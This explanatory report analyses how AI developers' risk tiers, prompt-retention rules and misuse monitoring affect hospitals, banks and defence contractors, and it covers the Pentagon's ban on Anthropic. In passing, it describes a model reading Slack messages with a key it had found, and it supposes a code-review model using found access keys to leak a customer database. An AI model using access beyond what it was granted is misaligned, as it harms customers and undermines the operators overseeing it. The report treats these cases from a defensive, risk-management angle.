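Anthropic holds the retained data for customers who buy directly from it, but not for everyone who goes through a cloud company. Press accounts usually describe Anthropic as holding the data, without making this distinction. The product names add to the confusion, because Amazon and Google each offer Claude in two ways, and Anthropic handles the data in only one of them.

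| Where the hospital buys Claude | Who handles the retained data | Anthropic's BAA |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Available |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Not available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, inside its own cloud | Not available; ask Amazon |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google, inside its own cloud | Not available; ask Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Not among the services Anthropic lists |
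| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's own pages disagree |

The table is based on Anthropic's account. Amazon and Google set the terms for data in their own clouds, so a hospital should confirm the rows about them with each company.

Two of Anthropic's help pages list Claude on Foundry among the services its BAA can cover, once Anthropic has enabled the HIPAA configuration on the customer's Azure subscription. A footnote on a third page excludes services bought through an outside cloud provider. That footnote belongs to a row about Google, so it may be too broad. A hospital should still get written confirmation from Anthropic that the BAA applies before using patient data on Foundry. It would also need a separate Azure subscription for Covered Models if its present one has ZDR.

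### The backlash and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Competitors didn't follow, and some large customers held back from using the models. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

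Willing also reported that health care providers, banks and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing such data violates privacy frameworks and EU data protection law. This overstates what HIPAA prohibits, and EU law also allows a supplier to store personal data under certain conditions. The objections in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* are more mundane and more convincing. A company that adds another holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its internal auditors. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers weren't authorized to see it.

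On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. EFS stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems search across this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords or keys, and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

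An early version came out on 23 November. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the cloud service would run Anthropic's software for occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, adds that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversations behind it. Anthropic's alert matters to a hospital that wants complete secrecy from the company, because the September announcement mentioned only alerts to the customer.

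Anthropic still requires 30-day retention by default for Fable 5.2, according to its November page for the model, and Metz reports that EFS customers must also keep the data for 30 days. With EFS, "zero data retention" means that Anthropic retains nothing, but the customer's copy still has to be protected. Several headlines gave the impression that the retention requirement had gone, and Willing's September article used the word "drops". The verb in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) is more accurate.

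A hospital's own security team now has to read the alerts, including at weekends. The stored prompts put patient data in a new place, so the hospital should include them in its risk analysis. It also needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the cloud company, which 2016 guidance from the US health department requires even if the company doesn't have the encryption key.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the November release as a public beta. Anthropic's BAA generally excludes beta features unless the company lists them as eligible. A hospital shouldn't assume it can use EFS with patient data until Anthropic confirms that the BAA covers it.

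Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models, but not the Mythos models, with ordinary ZDR. This might suit the hospital's programmers best, since the BAA already covers Claude Code with ZDR and Anthropic's authorisation would remove the block on Fable. But the option is temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it. It is also meant for a customer's own internal applications, so a chatbot for patients might not qualify.

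### When another model answers

Like the retention rule, Fable 5.2's safeguards matter to a hospital. They detect risky questions about biology or cybersecurity, and in most Claude applications a less capable model then answers instead, Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Customers who build their own software on the API must set up this fallback themselves.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it estimated that the fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is of little use to an infectious disease laboratory, which routinely asks about dangerous microbes. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in biology, and researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards through its life sciences verification programme.

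Model switching matters most in validated software, which someone has tested to show that it does its clinical job reliably. For example, a company might test a program that uses Fable to summarise bacterial test results for doctors, and find its error rate on 2,000 old reports acceptable. If Opus 5 answers instead whenever a report mentions a flagged microbe, the measured rate no longer applies to those reports, and mistakes in them may do the most harm.

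The maker can test both models and record which one wrote each summary, or it can leave the fallback off and have the program tell the doctor that no summary is available. The second approach is simpler and probably safer, as long as a refusal can't look like a normal result. Either way, the maker has to know that a switch has happened. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic had quietly downgraded some requests to Fable 5 and changed course within two days of its release.

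The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that only drafts discharge letters usually falls outside this definition. The FDA sorts devices into three classes according to the controls needed to make them safe and effective. After the FDA clears a device through its most common route, the maker must file a new submission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)). The maker can sometimes avoid this by getting the FDA to approve a plan for the changes in advance.

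Replacing the model inside a diagnostic program could be such a change, whether the reason is a safety filter or a cheaper contract. That provision, the FDA's three classes, and HIPAA's privacy and security rules do not refer to a developer's capability tiers.

### OpenAI's terms for Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but didn't impose a general retention rule like Anthropic's. Two weeks before the rating, OpenAI agreed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some dangers show only across several interactions. It proposed to keep ZDR available through Private Safety Processing, a system that resembles EFS. Customers keep the content on infrastructure they control, automated systems look for patterns, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem.

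By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and a customer needs its approval for ZDR. It can also make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice. Under one form of this exception, OpenAI stores the content encrypted and its staff can't read it unless the law requires them to. Under a stricter form, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI makes these exceptions for individual customers, whereas Anthropic's rule depends on the model.

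A hospital with OpenAI's BAA may process patient data under either exception once OpenAI has set up the hospital's account for this, but only through certain parts of the API. OpenAI's BAA doesn't cover live web search, for instance, while Anthropic's covers web search in its HIPAA-ready products.

A hospital approved for ZDR can therefore use the model with the highest published cyber rating without OpenAI storing its prompts. It needs a special arrangement to use Fable 5.2 without its prompts being stored.

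## Finance: what banks must do when a model's risk tier changes

Banks face the same changes to monitoring and data storage as hospitals, but their supervisors also examine how they choose suppliers and how they would cope if a supplier failed. In 2026 those supervisors worried that criminals might use the most capable AI models to attack banks, and that banks might lose control of the ones they use themselves. The supervisors mostly pointed banks to existing rules.

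### What supervisors said about frontier AI

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The statement is almost entirely about cyberattacks. They judged that current models already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster, at lower cost and on a larger scale. They wanted boards to understand the threat and wanted firms to fix security flaws faster, keep track of the outside software in their networks and recover quickly from disruption. They also suggested AI-enabled defences. JPMorganChase already had such tools through Project Glasswing, but most small banks did not.

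The authorities used "should" throughout their statement and explained in a footnote that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) treats the statement as a signal of how the FCA will apply its existing rules. A UK bank that doesn't follow the statement could therefore breach the operational resilience rules behind it, but not the statement itself.

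In September the UK regulators published two pieces on firms' own use of frontier models, both limited to cyber defence. The FCA reviewed what firms were doing, and the Bank of England described "harnesses", the tools, data and controls that surround a model. Firms told the regulators that the harness affected their results more than the model did, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. Neither publication added rules. The Bank also plans to include advanced AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test may change banks' behaviour more than the May statement did, because it will assess how they would respond to those threats.

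The evidence about the European Central Bank (ECB) is second-hand. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, cites unnamed people who said that the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks for better recovery plans. Supervisors feared that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. That fear has some basis, since the security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. The ECB is restating an existing duty, because EU law already requires banks to plan for recovery.

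US supervisors concentrated on banks' own use of AI. According to the same report, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) asked banks whether they used Chinese-developed models, what limits they placed on AI agents, and how they could shut an agent down. The FDIC has also requested comments on its technology examinations, which cover both concerns, but the request doesn't impose any duty on banks. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experimentation.

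In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of the AI they use, including generative AI and agents, and assess how much each use matters. The guidelines would add to what the authority expects of banks, but the proposal was not binding.

### New US guidance that leaves out generative AI

US banks have long had guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money through decisions based on a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a credit score. A bank should normally validate an important model before first using it and monitor it afterwards, even if the model's vendor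 won't reveal how it works.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a generative AI tool that drafts letters, but the agencies still expect a bank to determine suitable controls for it through its own governance. Advice that cites SR 11-7 as the standard for a chatbot is out of date.

Despite the exclusion, the guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model that uses income figures Astra has read from payslips. The guidance counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk, so a bank has a reason to check the scores again if a new version of Astra reads payslips differently.

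The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if weak management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

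The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that an executive order made "super intelligence" the government's term for what it had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even a tool that drafts letters. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework or to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

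The framework includes four risk tiers, which examiners may use to decide how closely to look at a particular use of AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- its effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- how well people can explain the output
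- the system's provenance

The OCC gives the example of a simple agent with authority to start transactions, which might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

The OCC's tiers are unrelated to the developer's. Tier 1 is the most critical in the OCC's system but the lowest in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so a bank that records both should label each tier with its source.

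### Supplier rules in the US and the EU

The federal agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk management covers supplier relationships from planning and initial checks through contracting and monitoring to termination. It describes sound practice, including closer oversight of suppliers that support critical activities, and doesn't have the force of law. In May 2026, four trade groups proposed reforms in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), but the 2023 guidance was still on the OCC's website that November.

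Banks have firmer duties when customer data is involved. Under the security standards for national banks (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix B), a bank must choose suppliers carefully, require them by contract to protect customer information, and adjust its security programme when its technology or outsourcing changes.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and binds banks directly. It covers ongoing digital services that a bank buys, which would normally include access to an AI model. Each bank must keep a register of its contracts for these services. The contracts must state, among other things, where the supplier stores and processes data and when the bank can end the contract.

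DORA is stricter about services that support a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances or interrupt its services. The supplier of such a service must agree to report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service, and the bank needs a tested exit plan. The supplier would be contractually required to tell the bank if the developer's new filters would stop a critical tool from working as agreed, but not if only the model's risk tier changed.

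### A bank's model gets the top cyber rating

Suppose an American national bank with $60 billion in assets and its subsidiary in Dublin use the same frontier model for two jobs. It reviews changes to the code of their payment software, and it drafts letters to customers with overdue loans. The developer announces that the model has reached its top cybersecurity tier. From now on it will stop agents that seem to exceed their authority, and it will store prompts for 30 days. (The example combines OpenAI's monitoring of Astra with Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models.)

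In the table, a step is "required" if a binding rule mandates it, "expected" if supervisors' guidance treats it as sound practice, and "prudent" if it is only good advice.

| Step | American bank | Dublin subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Expected: 2023 supplier guidance | Required: DORA, Article 28 |
| Importance of each use | Expected: 2023 supplier guidance | Required: DORA, Articles 8 and 28 |
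| Contract and data review | Required for customer data: 12 CFR Part 30, Appendix B. Otherwise expected: 2023 supplier guidance | Required: DORA, Articles 28 and 30, and EU data protection law for personal data |
| Retesting | Prudent: Steptoe | Required if the bank's systems change: DORA, Article 9. Otherwise prudent |
| Approval | Prudent, unless the bank's own policy requires it | Required if the bank's systems change: DORA, Article 9. Otherwise prudent |
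| Notice to the supervisor | Not required for a new rating; required for a serious breach | Not required for a new rating; required for a major incident (DORA, Article 19) or when a function becomes critical or important (Article 28) |
| Fallback | Expected for critical activities: 2023 supplier guidance | Required for critical or important functions: DORA, Article 28 |

**Inventory.** Both banks need to know which version of the model they use, and where. DORA's register is organised around contracts, so the subsidiary could fill it in correctly without knowing which model drafts its letters. Other suppliers may use the model too. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a law firm's article in National Law Review, advises listing AI inside suppliers' products too, along with the data it can access and the actions it can take.

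Forrester would go further and move every supplier that uses Fable 5 into a different criticality tier. That seems too crude, because using Fable to format slides doesn't make a supplier critical to the bank, and a supplier that moves money may already be critical even if it uses a weaker model.

**Importance of each use.** The letters contain names and debts, but an employee reads each one before it goes out. The code reviewer only leaves comments, but if the code it reads contains access keys, a model with strong hacking skills could use them to reach other systems.

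If the model can also deploy its own changes to the payment software, its use is much closer to the OCC's Tier 1. The model would have posed some of this danger before the announcement, but the rating is a good reason to remove any access the model doesn't need.

**Contract and data review.** The developer will now hold a month of letters about people's debts. The banks must check whether their contracts and privacy notices allow this, where the developer will keep the copies, and who may read a flagged conversation. The American bank must include the stored copies in its security programme. The subsidiary must also make sure its data-processing agreement covers them.

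Steptoe and the National Law Review article both suggest asking suppliers for notice of material changes to their AI, but a developer may refuse to alter its standard terms for a medium-sized bank. The 2023 guidance acknowledges that banks sometimes have little bargaining power, and says they should understand the remaining risk before accepting it.

The new safeguards could make the model refuse to explain a flaw in the bank's own code, or stop a review halfway through. To check, the banks could run the model on 200 old code changes with known faults and count the flaws it misses, the requests it refuses and the jobs the monitor interrupts. If the developer has also changed the model, they should test it on old letters and look for wrong amounts and dates, because an incorrect repayment deadline can break consumer protection law whether a person or a model wrote it.

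If the letter-drafting model is the same and only the storage period has changed, repeating the accuracy tests would achieve little. But under the OCC's framework, according to Steptoe, a single validation may not be enough for systems that change through suppliers' updates. American examiners may therefore ask about retesting, even though the model risk guidance doesn't call for it.

Someone other than the programmers who want to keep the tool should decide whether to approve its continued use. That person needs a short record of the changes, the test results and the remaining limits. DORA requires the subsidiary to record, test and approve changes to its own systems. Monitoring on the developer's servers may not count as such a change, but the subsidiary would be wise to treat it as one if the monitoring alters the service.

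**Notice to the supervisor.** Neither bank has to report the rating, because nothing has gone wrong. US banks must tell their regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The American bank probably wouldn't have to report the monitor interrupting code review for a morning, but it may well have to report the model sending customer records to an outsider.

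The subsidiary must also tell its supervisor when a function supported by an outside service becomes critical or important. That might happen if the subsidiary began to rely on the model to run payments as well as to review code.

If a bank loses access to a model, staff can write overdue-loan letters from templates for a few weeks. Code review is harder to replace, so banks need trained reviewers or a second model that they have already tested. An exit plan can't rely entirely on a contractual transition period. In the June 2026 outage, Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, so a promise of 90 days' continued service would not have helped.

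A second model from the same developer would have worked in June, since Opus 4.8 stayed available. A model from another developer protects the banks better if the first developer has to suspend all service. But US export controls apply to both developers if both are American, so the subsidiary may want a model it can run on its own computers. Building the harness in separate parts may also make it easier to replace individual tools, according to Mondaq.

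### Whether the rating itself creates a duty

The changes in data handling, service and access set off the two banks' duties, and would have done so without the rating.

The UK joint statement, the April model risk guidance and DORA don't mention developers' capability tiers. The tiers in the OCC's framework, as law firms describe it, depend on how the bank uses the system. Of the seven factors, provenance comes closest to the developer's rating, but it covers matters such as whether the bank built or bought the system. An internal drafting tool could therefore stay in the OCC's Tier 4, the lowest, after its developer rated the model Critical. A model with no developer rating could move into Tier 1 if the bank let it make payments without approval.

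Steptoe also notes that a change in what an agent is permitted to do can materially alter its risk, even when the underlying model stays the same. A bank that watches only for developers' announcements would miss such a change.

Where no rule links a developer's risk tier to a bank's duties, the bank can create that link in its own policy. If the policy requires a committee to approve any model rated Critical, the developer's announcement of that rating triggers a review. Such a rule is convenient but works poorly on its own, because Anthropic has no cyber tier and xAI has no capability tiers at all. A better policy would also require a review when the supplier changes the model, its safeguards, its data terms or its permissions.

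### Whether a published rating makes harm foreseeable

The rating could still matter in a negligence case, where the court generally asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. Suppose the code reviewer finds an access key, uses it to open a customer database and leaks the contents. The bank might say that nobody could have expected this from a tool that comments on code. A customer's lawyer would answer that the developer had publicly given the model its highest hacking rating, and that the bank left the key where the model could find it.

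An American judge, Learned Hand, put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose removing the model's unneeded access would cost $40,000 a year, and a serious breach would cost $20 million. If the bank reasonably puts the chance of a breach at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $20,000 and the precaution looks too expensive. At 1 in 200, the expected loss is $100,000 and the bank should pay for the precaution. The lawyer would argue that the rating made the higher estimate the reasonable one. Courts seldom have such precise numbers, but the example shows how public information can change what counts as careful.

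The argument has limits, because the rating measures what a model can do, not how often it misbehaves. Astra caused fewer unwanted outcomes in OpenAI's simulated workplaces than the lower-rated Sol, so a bank that moved from Sol to Astra could say it had chosen the better-behaved model. The bank could also point out that OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release, but its defence would be weaker if it relied on that judgement without checking the model's access to the bank's systems.

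The harm must also be the kind the warning was about. A Critical cyber rating is some evidence that a bank should have foreseen unauthorised access to its database, but almost none that it should have foreseen a wrong date in a letter.

The system card may be stronger evidence than the rating, because it describes how Astra read Slack messages using a key it had found. This closely resembles the accident in the example, and a bank that had read the card would find it hard to call such an accident unimaginable.

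If courts looked only at ratings, banks would have a reason to prefer developers that publish none. It would be fairer for courts to consider everything a careful bank could have learned, including independent tests, earlier incidents and the model's behaviour in the bank's own trials. A bank that used Grok then couldn't defend itself simply by saying that xAI had never assigned the model a tier.

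A supervisor could make a similar argument without a lawsuit. The April guidance does not cover generative AI, but it preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices, and banks that use the technology remain subject to that power. If a bank ignored a published warning and left an agent with access to its payment system, an examiner could cite the warning as evidence of poor management. The examiner would fault the bank for allowing the access, and the model's risk rating would make the bank's explanation harder to believe.

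## Defence: contractors, controlled information and vendor bans

A US military contractor has less freedom than a bank in how it handles a supplier's new storage rule, because its contract sets the security standard for any cloud service that receives certain government information. In 2026 contractors also had to deal with a Pentagon ban on Anthropic, which followed a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

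### The safeguarding clause

The main rule is a standard contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), in the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause protects "covered defense information", which includes controlled unclassified information (CUI), material that is sensitive but not secret. *Subpart 204.73* of the DFARS, which governs the clause, lists engineering drawings, specifications, manuals and source code as examples of technical information.

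A defence contractor must provide "adequate security" for its unclassified systems that handle controlled information, including those another company runs for it (Federal Register, 2016). In practice, it must meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard.

If a contractor uses an outside cloud provider to store, process or transmit covered defense information, paragraph (b)(2)(ii)(D) requires it to ensure that the provider's security is equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and Moderate is the middle of its three main levels. The provider must also be able to support the contractor after a cyber incident. The contractor must report an incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case investigators want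 them.

A prime contractor, which deals with the Pentagon directly, must pass the clause on to any subcontractor whose work involves covered defense information or operationally critical support, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. A small subcontractor can therefore owe the same duties as the large company that hired it. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt. A subcontractor reports cyber incidents directly to the Pentagon and gives the report number to the company that hired it.

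### Certification after the July 2026 suspension

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they met the standard. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began rolling out in November 2025, was supposed to add outside checks in stages. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next stage, Phase 2, four months before it was due to start.

| CMMC level | Information | Who assesses the contractor | Position after July 2026 |
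|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | The contractor | In force |
| 2, self-assessment | CUI | The contractor | In force |
| 2, certification | CUI | An accredited outside assessor | Suspended |
| 3 | Certain CUI | A Pentagon assessment centre | Suspended |

Small suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. The Pentagon agreed that the audit programme was driving innovative companies away.

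The suspension left the underlying standard unchanged. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the Pentagon will keep enforcing it through self-assessments and some assessments of its own. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* explains that existing contracts may still contain the suspended terms, because officials will remove them only before the next option period or at the next scheduled amendment. A task force had 60 days to propose reforms. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) still described the review as under way on 31 August, so a company preparing a bid should check its outcome.

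Self-assessment is also risky for contractors, because they must affirm every year that they comply. Taft's *Are you CMMC Ready?* warns that those that don't comply can lose contracts or be held liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

### A subcontractor and a 30-day copy

Suppose the machine shop makes valve bodies for a warship's pumps. Its engineers want a frontier model to turn the shipbuilder's drawings into inspection plans. The drawings are CUI, and the subcontract contains the safeguarding clause. The model's fictional developer has put the model in a class like Anthropic's Covered Models and therefore stores every prompt for 30 days.

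The clause covers providers that process or transmit the drawings, so the developer would have to meet the FedRAMP standard even if it stored nothing. The storage rule gives the shop a second system to check, because the model may run in an approved cloud while the prompts go to a monitoring system that the approval doesn't cover. Claude received FedRAMP authorisation for High workloads in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before relying on that authorisation, a customer would need to know which products and stored data it covers.

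Storing prompts also makes a breach worse. If the engineers send 50 prompts each working day and the developer deletes each one after 30 days, it will hold about 1,000 at any time. The shop needs the developer to report a breach quickly and suspend automatic deletion, which could otherwise destroy evidence that the Pentagon wants kept for 90 days.

The copy causes a bigger problem under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's export rules for military items. Drawings of specially designed warship parts are normally "technical data", and here too, showing them to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export (22 CFR 120.50). Under Anthropic's rule, approved staff may open a flagged conversation. If this developer has the same rule and a French citizen on a work visa reviews the conversation, the shop may have exported a drawing without a licence.

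The regulations don't treat sending or storing encrypted data as an export if, among other conditions, the data stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient (22 CFR 120.54(a)(5)). This rule is unlikely to help here, because the developer has to decrypt a prompt before the model can answer it. FedRAMP Moderate doesn't help either, because it doesn't limit a provider's staff to US persons. The shop would need a written promise that only US persons can open its prompts. June's export-control directive didn't cover this, because it restricted access to Anthropic's models, not to customers' data.

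The shop must then add the service to its system security plan and consider whether its Level 2 self-assessment is still accurate. CMMC has the same FedRAMP requirement for cloud providers that handle CUI (32 CFR 170.19). If the developer doesn't meet that requirement, the shop can't truthfully affirm that it complies. With Phase 2 suspended, there may be no outside assessor to catch the mistake before the government does.

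The shop could look for a government version of the model, or run a downloadable model on computers that already meet the standard. Deleting the Navy's name from the prompts would help very little, because the dimensions are the sensitive part. The developer's risk tier for the model does not appear in the clause, the arms regulations or CMMC.

### How contract terms led to a vendor ban

Had the shop chosen Claude, it would first have needed to know whether it could use Anthropic's products for military work at all.

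US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the California court, the terms for Claude Gov, the military version, were looser than Anthropic's ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or enforce the terms technically.

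In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.

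On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second as essential. At the same meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

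After Anthropic refused, on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). An appeals court attributed the FASCSA decision to a refusal by Anthropic, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

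### What contractors had to stop doing

The scope of the ban changed several times. In his announcement, Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that rule, a maker of army boots could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. Section 3252 does not give him that power. According to Lawfare's account of the hearing, government lawyers later told the California court that this broad ban was no longer part of the case.

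On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence suppliers. But according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said the section 3252 designation let contractors keep using Claude for non-military work, and even as a general coding tool for software in a national security system. They added that the Pentagon could forbid the coding work by a separate instruction.

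Contractors can't rely on those statements now, because they concerned the designation that the California court later struck down, and the FASCSA designation is still in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that contractors with two federal clauses in their contracts, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. It is uncertain whether these duties apply, because the clauses implement formal exclusion orders, which the act treats separately from the power Hegseth used. But the Pentagon has told some contractors directly to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems and deliverables, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

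A contractor whose programmers use Claude on a Navy project should read the contract and ask the contracting officer. Using Claude in the contractor's payroll department is less likely to cause a problem, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks administrative uses will need case-by-case assessment. The law firm gives the same advice to subcontractors outside the United States.

### Why the courts disagreed

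On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, didn't cover Anthropic.

The evidence before the judge weakened the Pentagon's case. Michael's four-page justification warned of hidden backdoors, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government also didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't access or alter a model once the military has installed it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here".

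The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The case depended largely on the wording of the act, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile actions listed before it, so the Pentagon had to show malice. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the act as Anthropic did.

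The majority also found that the designation resulted from the failed negotiations and not from Anthropic's public statements, which contradicts Lin's finding of retaliation.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is plausible, since people can manipulate a product without malice. The majority's evidence of risk seems weaker. The judges cited Claude's refusal of a health agency's requests, but that agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The two disputed limits on Claude Gov were promises in a contract and could not have made the model stop working during an operation. The Pentagon's better argument is that Anthropic trains each new version and could build such limits into the next one, although the Pentagon tests new versions before using them.

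On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon could meanwhile keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

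### A vendor ban compared with a risk tier

Michael explained the designation on CNBC on 20 November by citing Anthropic's terms of service, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company wouldn't allow battlefield management or weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the court record. In May he had called the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment". News reports in the court record suggest that the National Security Agency began using Mythos in April, a month after the designation.

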